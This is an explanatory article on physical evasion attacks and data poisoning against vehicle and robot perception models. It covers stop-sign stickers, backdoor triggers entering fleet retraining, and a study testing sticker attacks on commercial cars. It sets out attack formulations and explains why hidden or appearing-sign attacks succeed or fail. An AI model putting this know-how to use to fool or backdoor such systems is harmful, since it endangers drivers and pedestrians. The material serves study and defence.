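# Physical attacks that fool robots and vehicles, and attacks that poison the data they learn from

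## What is the difference between fooling a model and poisoning it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to defend those systems. It covers driverless cars, delivery robots and robot arms because they use such systems to interpret data from their cameras and other sensors. In an evasion attack, someone tries to make one of these machines go wrong by changing what it sees, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. A poisoning attack instead changes the examples engineers will use to train the machine's next model, so it has no effect until that model is in use.

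An attack that fools a model can also poison a later one if the fleet trains on its own recordings. A car films the stickered sign and uploads the footage, which becomes a training example for the next model.

### What a trained model is

A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as where the pedestrians and stop signs are. A driving model goes further and outputs steering and braking. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into the movements of a robot or vehicle. Each model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training the model, not by writing rules for things like stop signs. They collect recordings and label each one with the right answer. They then use a program to measure how far the model's answers are from the labels, and adjust the parameters until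 this measure, called the loss, is small.

Deployment follows training. The finished model runs on the vehicle and makes predictions about unlabeled scenes. Its parameters normally stay fixed then, so a car that misreads a sign on Monday still has the same model on Tuesday.

A developer with machines on the road can run a fleet learning loop, in which the machines record data, upload some of it, and receive a new version of the model retrained on it. An upload rule determines which recordings a machine sends back, and a label source supplies the right answer for each one. The label source can be a person, an offline model, the deployed model itself, or whatever the driver or operator did. An artefact is the physical thing an attacker adds to a scene, such as a sticker, a marking, a projected image or an object. A captured scene is a recording that contains an artefact and has entered the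 fleet's data store.

### The terms in NIST's taxonomy

The standard definitions come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks first by the stage of machine learning at which they happen.

In an evasion attack the model has finished training, and the attacker modifies an input so that the model gets it wrong. The taxonomy's physical examples include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. Two sorts of evasion recur in work on vehicles: a hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect an object that isn't there. (A misread stop sign is neither. The system finds the sign and gets its meaning wrong.)

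In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training. Data poisoning, the kind that matters for fleets, involves inserting or altering some of the training examples. Vassilev and colleagues also describe model poisoning, which tampers with the parameters directly, but nobody can do that with an object at the roadside, so "poisoning" from here on means data poisoning. It can degrade a model's performance overall or change its answers on only a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand.

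A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present, and the cue is the trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 work that the taxonomy credits as the first of its kind, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned that class to any image with the patch. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. The attacker has to plant the cue and then come back and show it. (Some fleet engineers use "trigger" for the upload rule as well, which is a different thing altogether.)

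In clean-label poisoning, every training example carries a correct label. The taxonomy defines the setting as one where the attacker does not control labelling. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus tools label it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary ones, but Vassilev and colleagues call the setting more realistic. Roads show why, because a person who sticks something on a sign controls what the camera records but has no direct control over the label.

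### Two attackers, two problems

The difference is clearest in symbols. Write $x$ for an input such as a camera image, $y$ for the right answer, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for $x$ departs from $y$. The evasion attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell(\theta;\ x+\delta,\ y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, for example those that stay inconspicuous or fit on a surface within reach. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ in $\Delta$ that maximizes the loss. The parameters $\theta$ are set before the attack, and the attack doesn't change them.

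(For a physical artefact, $x$ really stands for a whole family of images. Vassilev and colleagues list viewing distance, angle, lighting and the camera's own limits among the distortions that a change to a real sign has to survive.)

The poisoning problem, simplified from the version in Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, is

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(\hat\theta;\ T) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L(\theta;\ D_c \cup D_p), \qquad |D_p| \le \epsilon\,|D_c|$$

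$D_c$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples the attacker chooses, and $D_c \cup D_p$ is the two sets together. $L$ is the average loss over a set of examples, and $\arg\min$ means the parameters that make this loss smallest, which is what training looks for. The bars count examples, so $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. At 0.03, the attacker may add up to three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. $T$ is the set of test examples on which the attacker wants the model to fail.

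So in poisoning, the parameters are a result of training rather than a constant. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, likewise describes training as an "inner" optimisation problem inside the attacker's own. The attacker never changes $\hat\theta$ directly, because the developer produces it in good faith by running the usual training procedure on poisoned data.

The kind of poisoning depends on $T$. If $T$ is a sample of ordinary inputs, the attacker wants a model that is worse everywhere. If $T$ contains stop signs at one junction, the attack is targeted. If $T$ contains stop signs that bear a certain mark, the attack is a backdoor. Clean-label poisoning also requires every label $y$ in $D_p$ to be true.

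The second problem is much harder to solve than the first because each candidate $D_p$ in principle requires a new training run. Koh and colleagues call an exact solution intractable and use approximations. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that early attacks relied on solving the inner problem exactly, and that neural networks complicate this approach. Koh and colleagues' approximate attacks still raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% of poisoned data to its training set, despite filters for suspicious training data. But their models were linear text classifiers, and their attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, none of which a roadside attacker knows.

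This is a real obstacle for a deliberate attacker, but it should reassure the developer much less. The formula describes the worst set of examples for a given budget, and a set that nobody optimised can also do harm, even if it got into the data store by accident.

### One stop sign, twice

A car might fail to stop at a stop sign because a marking on the sign makes its model read it as a speed limit. In the first formula, $x$ is the view of the plain sign, $\delta$ is the marking, $y$ is "stop", and $\theta$ is the model's parameters as set at the factory or in the last update. The marking doesn't change $\theta$, so the car still reads an unmarked stop sign correctly a few streets on. Once a crew cleans the marked sign, traffic stops there as usual.

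Now suppose that before the crew arrived, many cars from the same fleet drove past, recorded the sign and uploaded the recordings. What the next model learns from those recordings depends heavily on the label given to the sign.

Suppose the label source makes the same mistake as the car and labels the marked stop sign "speed limit". If the data store holds 100,000 pictures of stop signs and 300 of them show the marked one, the poisoned share is 0.3%, which few overall accuracy figures would reveal. But every picture that contains the marking has the wrong label, so the model can learn to link the two with almost no loss of accuracy on the other pictures. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks can memorise poisoned examples without doing significantly worse on benign ones. Cleaning up the street no longer helps much, because the marking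 is now a trigger that may work even on stop signs where it would not have fooled the old model.

If the 300 pictures are instead labelled "stop", training on them resembles adversarial training, a defence that adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues rank it among the few defences that have held up against evasion. The next model will probably read the marked sign better.

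Even correctly labelled data could, in principle, make an attack possible. If the marking occurs only on stop signs in the training data, a model could come to treat the marking itself as evidence of a stop sign, and later report one on a blank wall that bears the same mark. This would be an appearing attack. How often anything like it happens has to be determined by experiment.

### Timing, reach and repair

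| | Evasion | Poisoning without a trigger | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm occurs | While the artefact is in view | After the retrained model ships | After the retrained model ships, when the trigger is in view |
| Which machines it reaches | Those that pass the artefact or a copy of it | All that receive the update and meet an affected input | All that receive the update and meet the trigger |
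| After someone removes the artefact | The error stops | The error continues | The fault stays, dormant until the trigger returns |
| What repairs it | Removing the artefact; hardening the model for a lasting fix | Removing the captured scenes and retraining | The same, or direct repair of the model |

Attackers can use evasion at more than one junction. Gupta and Passerone (2026) note in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of vehicle vision security, that people can replicate physical attacks across vehicles and locations with low-cost artefacts. A change designed to fool one model also often fools others, because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. But somebody has to put each copy on the street, whereas a poisoned update goes to cars that have never been near the sign.

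Poisoning takes effect only when the developer releases a model trained on the recorded scenes, so the developer can still discard those scenes before then. Evasion leaves no time for this because the car has to respond within moments.

Taking down the artefact used in an evasion attack leaves the model's weakness in place, so an identical sticker will work again. Adversarial training reduces the weakness but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Removing the artefact does not undo poisoning once the data have been collected. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an attack discovered in deployment back to the training examples responsible, and they list pruning, retraining and fine-tuning (further training on new data) as ways to restore a backdoored model. Fine-tuning can fail, because researchers have designed backdoors that survive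 it when it adjusts only the last few layers. If engineers repair the model but leave the captured scenes in the stored data, the model will learn from them again at the next retraining.

Evasion and poisoning also differ in the access they require. Gupta and Passerone rate evasion as feasible for attackers with low to medium capability and say that data poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline. That is surely right when a developer keeps training data locked away, but fleet learning weakens the assumption because the cars send recordings of public streets into the pipeline. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), another survey of poisoning, includes a closely related case among its standard settings, in which the developer controls training but gathers data from sources that an attacker may have had access to.

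Poisoning has precedents outside driving. Vassilev and colleagues say that it is difficult to mount in the real world, but they give three cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each, the attackers fed in bad examples after release and relied on the system to keep updating itself. Their account of attack detectors in industrial plants is closer to the situation of a vehicle fleet. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from normal running, to keep up with slow changes in the plant's signals. Researchers have shown that an attacker could imitate faulty sensors during that period, so that the detector learns to accept their signals and misses a real attack later. A public road is a much less convenient route for an attacker than e-mail, but these examples show that attackers can reach a training set through the data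 a system normally collects.

### Persistent poison

Not every captured scene is harmful, so the harmful ones need a definition. A persistent poison is a set of captured scenes that makes the retrained model behave worse than the same model retrained without them. In symbols, with $S$ for the captured scenes and $D$ for the rest of the training data,

$$L(\hat\theta_{D \cup S};\ T)\ >\ L(\hat\theta_{D};\ T)$$

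where the subscript gives the data behind each model and $T$ is a set of test scenes with known right answers.

The test for poisoning compares the model retrained on the captured scenes with one retrained without them. Comparing the retrained model with the old one can hide poisoning or suggest it where there is none. Suppose the deployed model misreads the marked sign on 60 of 100 test passes and the retrained model on 40. If the same retraining without the captured scenes would have lowered the figure to 15 because of other new data, the scenes caused 25 extra misreadings and are a persistent poison, even though the new model is better than the old one. Or suppose the retrained model misreads the sign 70 times, and would have done so without the scenes too. Then the new model is worse, but the scenes are not the cause.

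The definition does not require intent. A set of captured scenes can count as poison even if the person who put up the artefact meant only to fool one car, or meant nothing by it. The definition excludes scenes that merely fail to help. If a retrained model misreads the marked sign exactly as often as it would have without those scenes, it is vulnerable to evasion but has not been poisoned.

This comparison has two practical difficulties. Training involves randomness, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and a small gap between one pair proves little. The result also depends on the test set $T$. A backdoored model will pass a test on ordinary streets, because they don't contain the trigger, so $T$ has to include scenes with and without the artefact.

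### What a wreck at a junction can't tell you

If a car drives through a stop sign that has a sticker on it, the cause could be an evasion attack on an unpoisoned model or a backdoor that the sticker triggers. The model might also have been poisoned in a way unrelated to the sticker, or there might have been no attack. Gupta and Passerone discuss two non-malicious causes whose effects can resemble tampering: concept drift, where the world changes from what the training data captured, and model decay, where performance declines even without such a change. They add that weather, lighting and obstructed views can amplify or mask an attack.

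If an investigator peels off the sticker and the car stops on its next pass, that rules out some innocent explanations. But it doesn't distinguish evasion from a backdoor, because both cause the error only when the sticker is there. Inspecting the training data isn't an easy way to tell them apart either. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

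The two cases differ in where the model's parameters came from, which neither the crash video nor the car's detection log shows. To tell them apart, an investigator needs at least one other model for comparison, trained without the suspect scenes.

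## How does a scene on the road end up in training data?

To train a comparison model without the suspect scenes, an investigator must first find them, which requires knowing how recordings get from a car's cameras into a training set. The process has seven steps, and most recordings drop out along the way. The order varies slightly because some developers select the useful recordings before labelling them.

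| Step | What goes forward | What drops out | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Sensor data that the machine holds for a short time | What the machine uses once and discards | Software on the machine |
| Upload | Short clips from cars, often whole task attempts from robots | Most ordinary driving | The upload rule, and in some fleets the owner's consent |
| Storage | Recordings the developer may reuse | Recordings past their useful or legal life | The developer's retention policy |
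| Labelling | A recording paired with an answer | Recordings without a usable answer | The label source |
| Selection | Examples that should improve the model | Routine and repeated scenes | Engineers and search software |
| Retraining | Whatever lowers the loss, as changed parameters | Detail that doesn't help lower the loss | The training program, under the engineers' settings |
| Release | A model that passes its tests | Models that fail | Test results and the people who sign off |

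### Which recordings leave the machine

According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, its cars process camera video on board by default and don't record continuously. Only two kinds of camera clip can go to the company, each at most 30 seconds long. The car captures a Safety Event clip automatically after something serious, such as a collision or an airbag deployment, and Tesla links it to the vehicle's identification number. Fleet Learning clips help the company's networks learn to recognise things like lane lines and street signs. Tesla collects these only with the owner's consent and keeps them anonymous. So if the owner has declined to share data, a car can pass a marked stop sign without sending Tesla a picture of it, unless a safety event such as a crash happens there.

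After consent is given, an upload rule decides which clips a car sends, and Tesla publishes very little about that rule. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* states that the company collects these clips "only in limited scenarios" but doesn't name the scenarios. A newsletter article by codecompass00, *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, describes small classifiers that read the intermediate output of the car's own network. Each one scores the scene for something the engineers want more of, and if the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the data for people to review and label. This account is second-hand and may not match what the cars do now. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who heads the company's AI team, confirmed that Tesla mines its fleet for rare situations, but he skipped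 the details to avoid boring his audience.

Tesla selects only a small share of its fleet's driving for training. When the company moved to version 12 of its driving software, Elon Musk estimated that only one mile in 10,000 was useful for training, according to the trade news site Teslarati. The site also reported that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which Tesla's software picks the most valuable samples.

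A filter like this can make a rare scene much less rare. Let $p$ be the share of marked signs among all the stop signs a fleet passes, $u_1$ the chance that a car uploads a marked one, and $u_0$ the chance that it uploads a plain one. The share of marked signs among the uploaded pictures is then

$$s = \frac{p\,u_1}{p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_0}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one stop sign in a million has the marking, and that cars upload one plain sign in 10,000 but one marked sign in ten because it looks odd. Then $s$ is about 0.1%, a thousand times the marking's share on the road. If cars uploaded at random, $u_1$ and $u_0$ would be equal, and $s$ would equal the marking's share on the road. So the poisoned share of a training set, the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ in the poisoning formula, depends partly on a rule that the developer wrote to find unusual scenes.

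Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a model called the Critic, which examines the millions of miles the company's driverless taxis drive each week and flags undesirable behaviour. Feedback from riders and local communities adds further cases. The Critic would probably flag a car that braked hard for a phantom obstacle. It would have much less evidence of a failure if the car missed a real object that happened to stay out of its way.

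Waymo says the Critic is meant to keep the driving model from "grading its own homework". But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company builds both from the same foundation model, a large general model that it adapts to each job. If an artefact fools something they have in common, the Critic could miss what the driving model missed. Waymo gives no figures on this in either post.

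Mobileye supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles but doesn't give the rule that governs the uploads or say how much of the data is video.

Robot developers often don't need such a filter. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots practise jobs such as packaging phones and share what they learn. An operator marks each attempt, called an episode, as a success or a failure, and the episode then goes to training as a single record. An artefact on the workbench would therefore enter the data with the first episode in which a camera recorded it.

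### What the developer stores

Tesla's disclosure says the company keeps data only as long as necessary for the purpose, and gives no fixed periods. Safety Event clips may include the time and location. Tesla promises that nothing links Fleet Learning clips to the owner or the vehicle, but doesn't say whether the location stays with the clip. Removing that link protects drivers, but if the location is removed too, an engineer who needs every recording of one junction would have to search the images. Waymo writes of exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes) and gives no retention period in either post.

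Robot researchers publish more about which data they keep. The 96-robot system trains on a rolling window of recent successful episodes and uses failed ones only briefly, as search queries. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model that learns from its own work. The company keeps everything it has collected for a task, including episodes from older versions of the model. A captured scene would eventually drop out of the first system's data but stay in the second's until someone deleted it.

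### Who or what supplies the right answer

The oldest source of labels is a person who looks at a recording and marks what it shows. According to *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), it is common practice in the industry to run road tests and have human experts label the data. An annotator who sees a stop sign with a sticker on it will almost certainly label it "stop", because people can still recognize the sign even when the sticker confuses the network. But an annotator who sees a single frame of a figure projected onto the road might well mistakenly label it a pedestrian.

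Sifting through footage by hand is also a lot of work, so Tesla built a tool to sift through footage from its Full Self-Driving program, according to Nedelea (2021) in *Watch Tesla Auto Labeling Tool Working To Understand What It Does*. Singh's *How Tesla Will Automate Data Labeling for FSD* explains a Tesla patent for automating the same job. A patent doesn't show what a company uses, and Tesla's legal notices don't give the share of labels made by people or by software.

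An automatic labeller of this kind is an offline model, which runs in a data centre after the drive. It can be much larger than the model in the car because it doesn't have to respond in real time. It can also use the whole recording, so if a sign is blurred at eighty metres but legible at five, the model can read it at five and label the earlier frames to match. Waymo says that it uses "advanced auto-labelers" to categorise the driving data it has picked out. Waymo also trains what it calls Teacher models, which are too big to run in a car, and uses their outputs as labels to train smaller Student models to reproduce their performance.

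Other sensors also help an offline model. Lidar measures distance with laser light, so a figure projected onto the road would appear in a lidar recording as flat road. An offline model could compare the two recordings and reject the pedestrian that the camera seemed to show. Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar and radar, but clips from Tesla customers come from cameras, so an offline model has less to check them against. Tesla also runs its own vehicles to record camera and sensor data for developing its driver-assistance systems, according to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, but they would record the artefact only if they drove past it.

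The easiest label to get is the deployed model's own output, but using it would pass the car's misreading of the marked stop sign on to the next model. Waymo says that, for the driving it flags, it generates improved alternative behaviour and trains on that instead.

Robot developers train on the robots' own output after checking the results. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the next policy (the model that chooses actions) learns to imitate the movements robots made in successful episodes, with no new demonstrations at this stage. On phone packaging with 96 robots, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. But the operator judges only the outcome, so if a robot made a strange detour around a marking on the table and still packed the phone, the detour would go into the data as something to copy.

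A driver or remote operator can label a recording without meaning to. Tesla's driving network takes in camera video and other data and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Since version 12, according to Teslarati, Tesla has trained it on millions of clips of human driving, so training treats whatever the driver did next as the right answer. The network learns to stop at the marked sign if most drivers stop there, and to brake for projected figures if most drivers brake because they aren't sure what they're seeing.

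This kind of label gives the model the action to take but not the reason for it. Elluswamy said in his talk that the network has to reduce roughly two billion input tokens (small units of data) to two output tokens, and that engineers don't want it to learn that the car braked because some tree branches were shaking. An artefact that is in view whenever drivers brake could mislead it in the same way.

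For robots, the equivalent is teleoperation, in which a person remotely takes over the robot's arms when it gets into trouble. Amin and colleagues mark every such correction as good, regardless of their other measurements. They call this reasonable assuming experts always provide good corrections, but they also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, uses the same rule, and its dataset mixes teleoperated episodes, successful autonomous runs and human recoveries.

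### How one mark covers thousands of movements

Robot data can also be labeled by whether the task succeeded, a source of labels that cars mostly lack. An operator needs only a moment to label each episode, but the label is very coarse. In the work of Amin and colleagues, a robot has 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt and receives 50 commands a second, so one label may cover 10,000 commands. Some of those commands will have been good even if the episode failed, or bad even if it succeeded.

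They spread the mark over the episode with a second model, the value function. For each moment it estimates how many steps remain until the task is done, as a negative number, and it gives a very low value if it expects failure. Each step costs one point, so $r_i = -1$ for every step before the end. The advantage of the action at time $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

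where $V(o_t)$ is the value function's estimate from the observation $o_t$, and $N$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. Suppose the estimate is −500 now and −430 after 50 steps. Then $A_t = -50 - 430 + 500 = 20$. The robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the action was better than expected. (In practice they rescale the numbers.) If $A_t$ is above a threshold for the task, the action counts as positive. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, together with a note of whether each was positive. When the robot is at work, the developers always give it the positive note.

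The value function takes its input from the same cameras as the robot. An artefact that made a half-finished job look nearly done would raise $V(o_{t+N})$, and in principle the actions leading up to it would be scored too highly. The developers train the value function on whether episodes actually succeeded or failed, which limits this error.

### Selection, retraining and release

Selection determines how much each labelled scene counts in training. Mobileye describes a tool called Meteor that finds a failure in the recordings, proposes a reason for it, and searches millions of hours of driving for similar scenes. If the pattern holds, Meteor passes representative examples on for training. It ignores one-off events. Meteor might therefore ignore an artefact at a single junction but treat copies of it in several towns as a systematic weakness worth training on.

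Mobileye's second tool, Genario, generates synthetic versions of a failure in different weather and light, with the obstacles in different positions. Waymo can likewise turn real scenes into simulated ones and change the conditions. If a captured scene were used this way, the training set could contain many more versions of it than any car recorded. However, an artefact such as a sticker might be lost in Waymo's conversion, because the simulator works from a compact description of the scene that may leave it out.

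The 96-robot system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before a failed episode ended and searches successful episodes for segments in which the scene and the robot's posture were most similar. It typically retrieves ten segments and trains on them more often. It never uses the failed actions as examples to imitate.

Developers then have good reasons to retrain the model on the recordings. Patel and colleagues trained a traffic-light classifier on data from one simulated town, where it was 99.57% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 65.51% in a second town, and retraining on data from that town raised it to 98.25%. A developer who never retrained on data from new places would avoid poisoning through recordings, but the model would fail in those places.

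How long a captured scene can affect a model depends on where each retraining starts. Amin and colleagues begin every round from the same pre-trained model, which they found avoids drift. If engineers delete bad scenes from the task's data, the next model will retain nothing from them, provided the scenes weren't also in the pre-training data. The 96-robot system instead keeps updating one policy as new episodes arrive. After a scene leaves the rolling window of training data, what the policy learned from it may remain in the parameters until later training overwrites it.

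Before release, Waymo tests the new model in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes, and then applies its safety framework. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria and a governance structure for decisions such as software updates. Tesla's Elluswamy showed a clip in which an earlier version of the software passed too close to a person walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. When engineers replayed the scene with newer software, the car gave the pedestrian more room. Tesla can run this test on any failure it has recorded, but the test covers only the scenes the company has chosen to replay. By Elluswamy's count, Tesla's self-driving software goes to 1.3 million vehicles.

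### How soon a fooled moment can change the model

For cars, the published accounts describe a cycle with separate stages, but neither Waymo nor Mobileye gives its length in the posts above. Robot developers have shortened theirs a good deal. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. Episodes from the working robots join the older data, a central learner updates the policy, and the robots periodically receive the new version. The procedure typically takes a few hours of real-world interaction, and the average success rate reached 95%. AGIBOT (2026), the company behind that work, also reports gains within hours from an earlier, similar system.

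At this pace, an artefact that a robot sees in the morning could influence the whole fleet's policy by the afternoon, so people have less time to review the recordings. The stages also overlap. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots receive updated policies while collection is still going on, and may be running different versions at the same time. An investigator would need to identify both the robot that made a mistake and the version it was running.

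All of these systems still train on central computers. A robot or car that learned on board would adjust its own parameters from what it had just sensed. No recording would have to leave the machine, so there would be no upload rule and probably no annotator or offline model to correct the label. Nobody would test the changed model before it acted. Misreading one sign could change how the machine reads the next, but the damage would stay in that machine unless it shared its parameters with others. None of the developers above describes its vehicles or robots learning this way. Some papers use "online learning" for something slower. Patel and colleagues, for example, use it for retraining a model on data already recorded in a second town.

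A scene can also have a lasting effect on a fleet without any retraining. Waymo's cars use detailed maps as an additional input, and an AI-driven system updates these maps continuously. If an artefact misled that system, the wrong entry could reach every car that uses the map while the model's parameters stayed the same. Correcting the map would be enough to fix the error.

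## Which physical attacks have fooled real vehicles and robots?

Researchers have found it hard to mark a stop sign so that it fools every passing car. To attack vehicles and robots, they have tried stickers, road patches, projectors, billboards, striped patterns and signs with written orders. Some tested a model on its own by giving it photographs or video of the artefact. Others put the model in a simulator, where each mistake changes what the virtual camera sees next, or drove a real vehicle on a closed road. A few used cars that anyone can buy. An attack that works in one of these settings often fails in the next, and traffic signs are the best-documented case.

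### Stickers and posters on signs

Early attacks on image classifiers changed the pixels of a digital picture, often by amounts too small for a camera to pick up from a real object, and each change had to work on only one picture. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, instead optimised a single design over many images of the same sign, so that it would keep working as a car approached. Leaving out some details, their attacker solves

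$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\|\delta\| + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[\ell(\theta;\ x+\delta,\ y^*)\big]$$

Here $y^*$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, $X$ is the collection of views of the sign, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those views. $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it small. The other symbols mean the same as in the evasion formula.

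Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier give the wrong answer the researchers had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Against a second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

However, the tests did not use any car's own system. Eykholt and colleagues designed the stickers with full knowledge of both classifiers, which they had built themselves. The classifiers also received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. Another group reported at about that time that detectors, the models that find objects in a scene, resisted altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to one detector, but that was also a research model.

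### Four cars on sale

Carmakers don't publish their sign-reading models, so an outsider has to design an attack against a public model, called the surrogate, and hope it also works on the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well such attacks work on cars on sale.

Wang and colleagues chose hiding attacks, because a hidden sign removes the function altogether. Three published methods, RP2 from Eykholt's group and the later SIB and FTE, had already transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers, then made sticker designs for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

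Of the four cars, one could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The team tested each pair with three attacks and two surrogate models, for 30 combinations, and drove each combination three times. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. All four cars read the unaltered signs every time.

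The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average transfer rate of 51.6% reported in the original papers. Both successes were with stop signs against the same car, which read every altered speed limit sign correctly. The published rates also ranked the attacks incorrectly. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had fooled a commercial car of undisclosed make, but it failed against all four cars. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

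Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% comes from a different definition of success. Earlier researchers mostly measured the share of images in which the attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign at the point where the driver needed it. Their measure is closer to what matters on the road, although failing to display a sign is not the same as driving through a junction.

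The four cars were among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which one they left out or which one the stickers fooled. They estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because it counts every car the five brands sold, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

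### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

Wang and colleagues then looked for the reason behind so many failures. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run. A speed limit, for instance, appeared on the display as the car passed the place where the sign had been. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds of it leaving view, but these cars stored the sign and its position until they had driven past.

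Once the car detects a sign, the sign stays in its memory until the car has passed it. The stickers in a hiding attack therefore have to work during the whole approach, because one clear look at the sign defeats the attack. An appearing attack needs only one moment of false detection.

To put numbers on this, divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and memorise a sign. Suppose the attack has the same chance $x$ of fooling the model in each stretch, and that the stretches are independent. Then

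$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{appear}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97% of the time. Measured frame by frame on the model's output alone, both would have a 50% success rate.

In the full version, $x$ can vary with distance, and $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the model first detects the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. Wang and colleagues applied this to the three hiding attacks on research models. The last two columns of the table are for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

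| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars | Frames in which the sign disappeared | Success rate with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so a car with sign memory would nearly always catch it. On average, the attacks worked in 39.1% of frames, but their success rate was only 12.6% when they had to transfer to six models that the attacker didn't know. Under the same transfer conditions and with sign memory, the version of SIB that makes a false sign appear succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the version that hides a sign.

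Sign memory is a convincing explanation, but it can't be the whole one. C1, the car that never showed sign memory, also resisted every attack, and the one car that the stickers fooled did have sign memory. Wang and colleagues present memory only as one potential major factor. C1 may have resisted because its model differed more from the surrogates.

The result also depends on the stretches being independent, but the same sticker in the same light tends to work throughout an approach or fail throughout. In the car tests, each combination worked either all three times or never. If all stretches of an approach had the same outcome, memory would make no difference, and both attacks would succeed at rate $x$.

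Higher speed, however, makes it easier to hide a sign, because the car has less time to detect it. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but about two at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, the stickers must work in every one-second stretch. If they work in 90% of those stretches, a hiding attack would succeed about 25% of the time at 5 mph and 81% of the time at 30 mph. The slow rooftop drives may therefore have made hiding look harder than it is on an ordinary street.

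Wang and colleagues didn't test appearing attacks on the four cars, so the 64.2% is a prediction from research models. They also didn't study attacks that turn one sign into another, such as making a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The outcome of those attacks would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one, which is still an open question.

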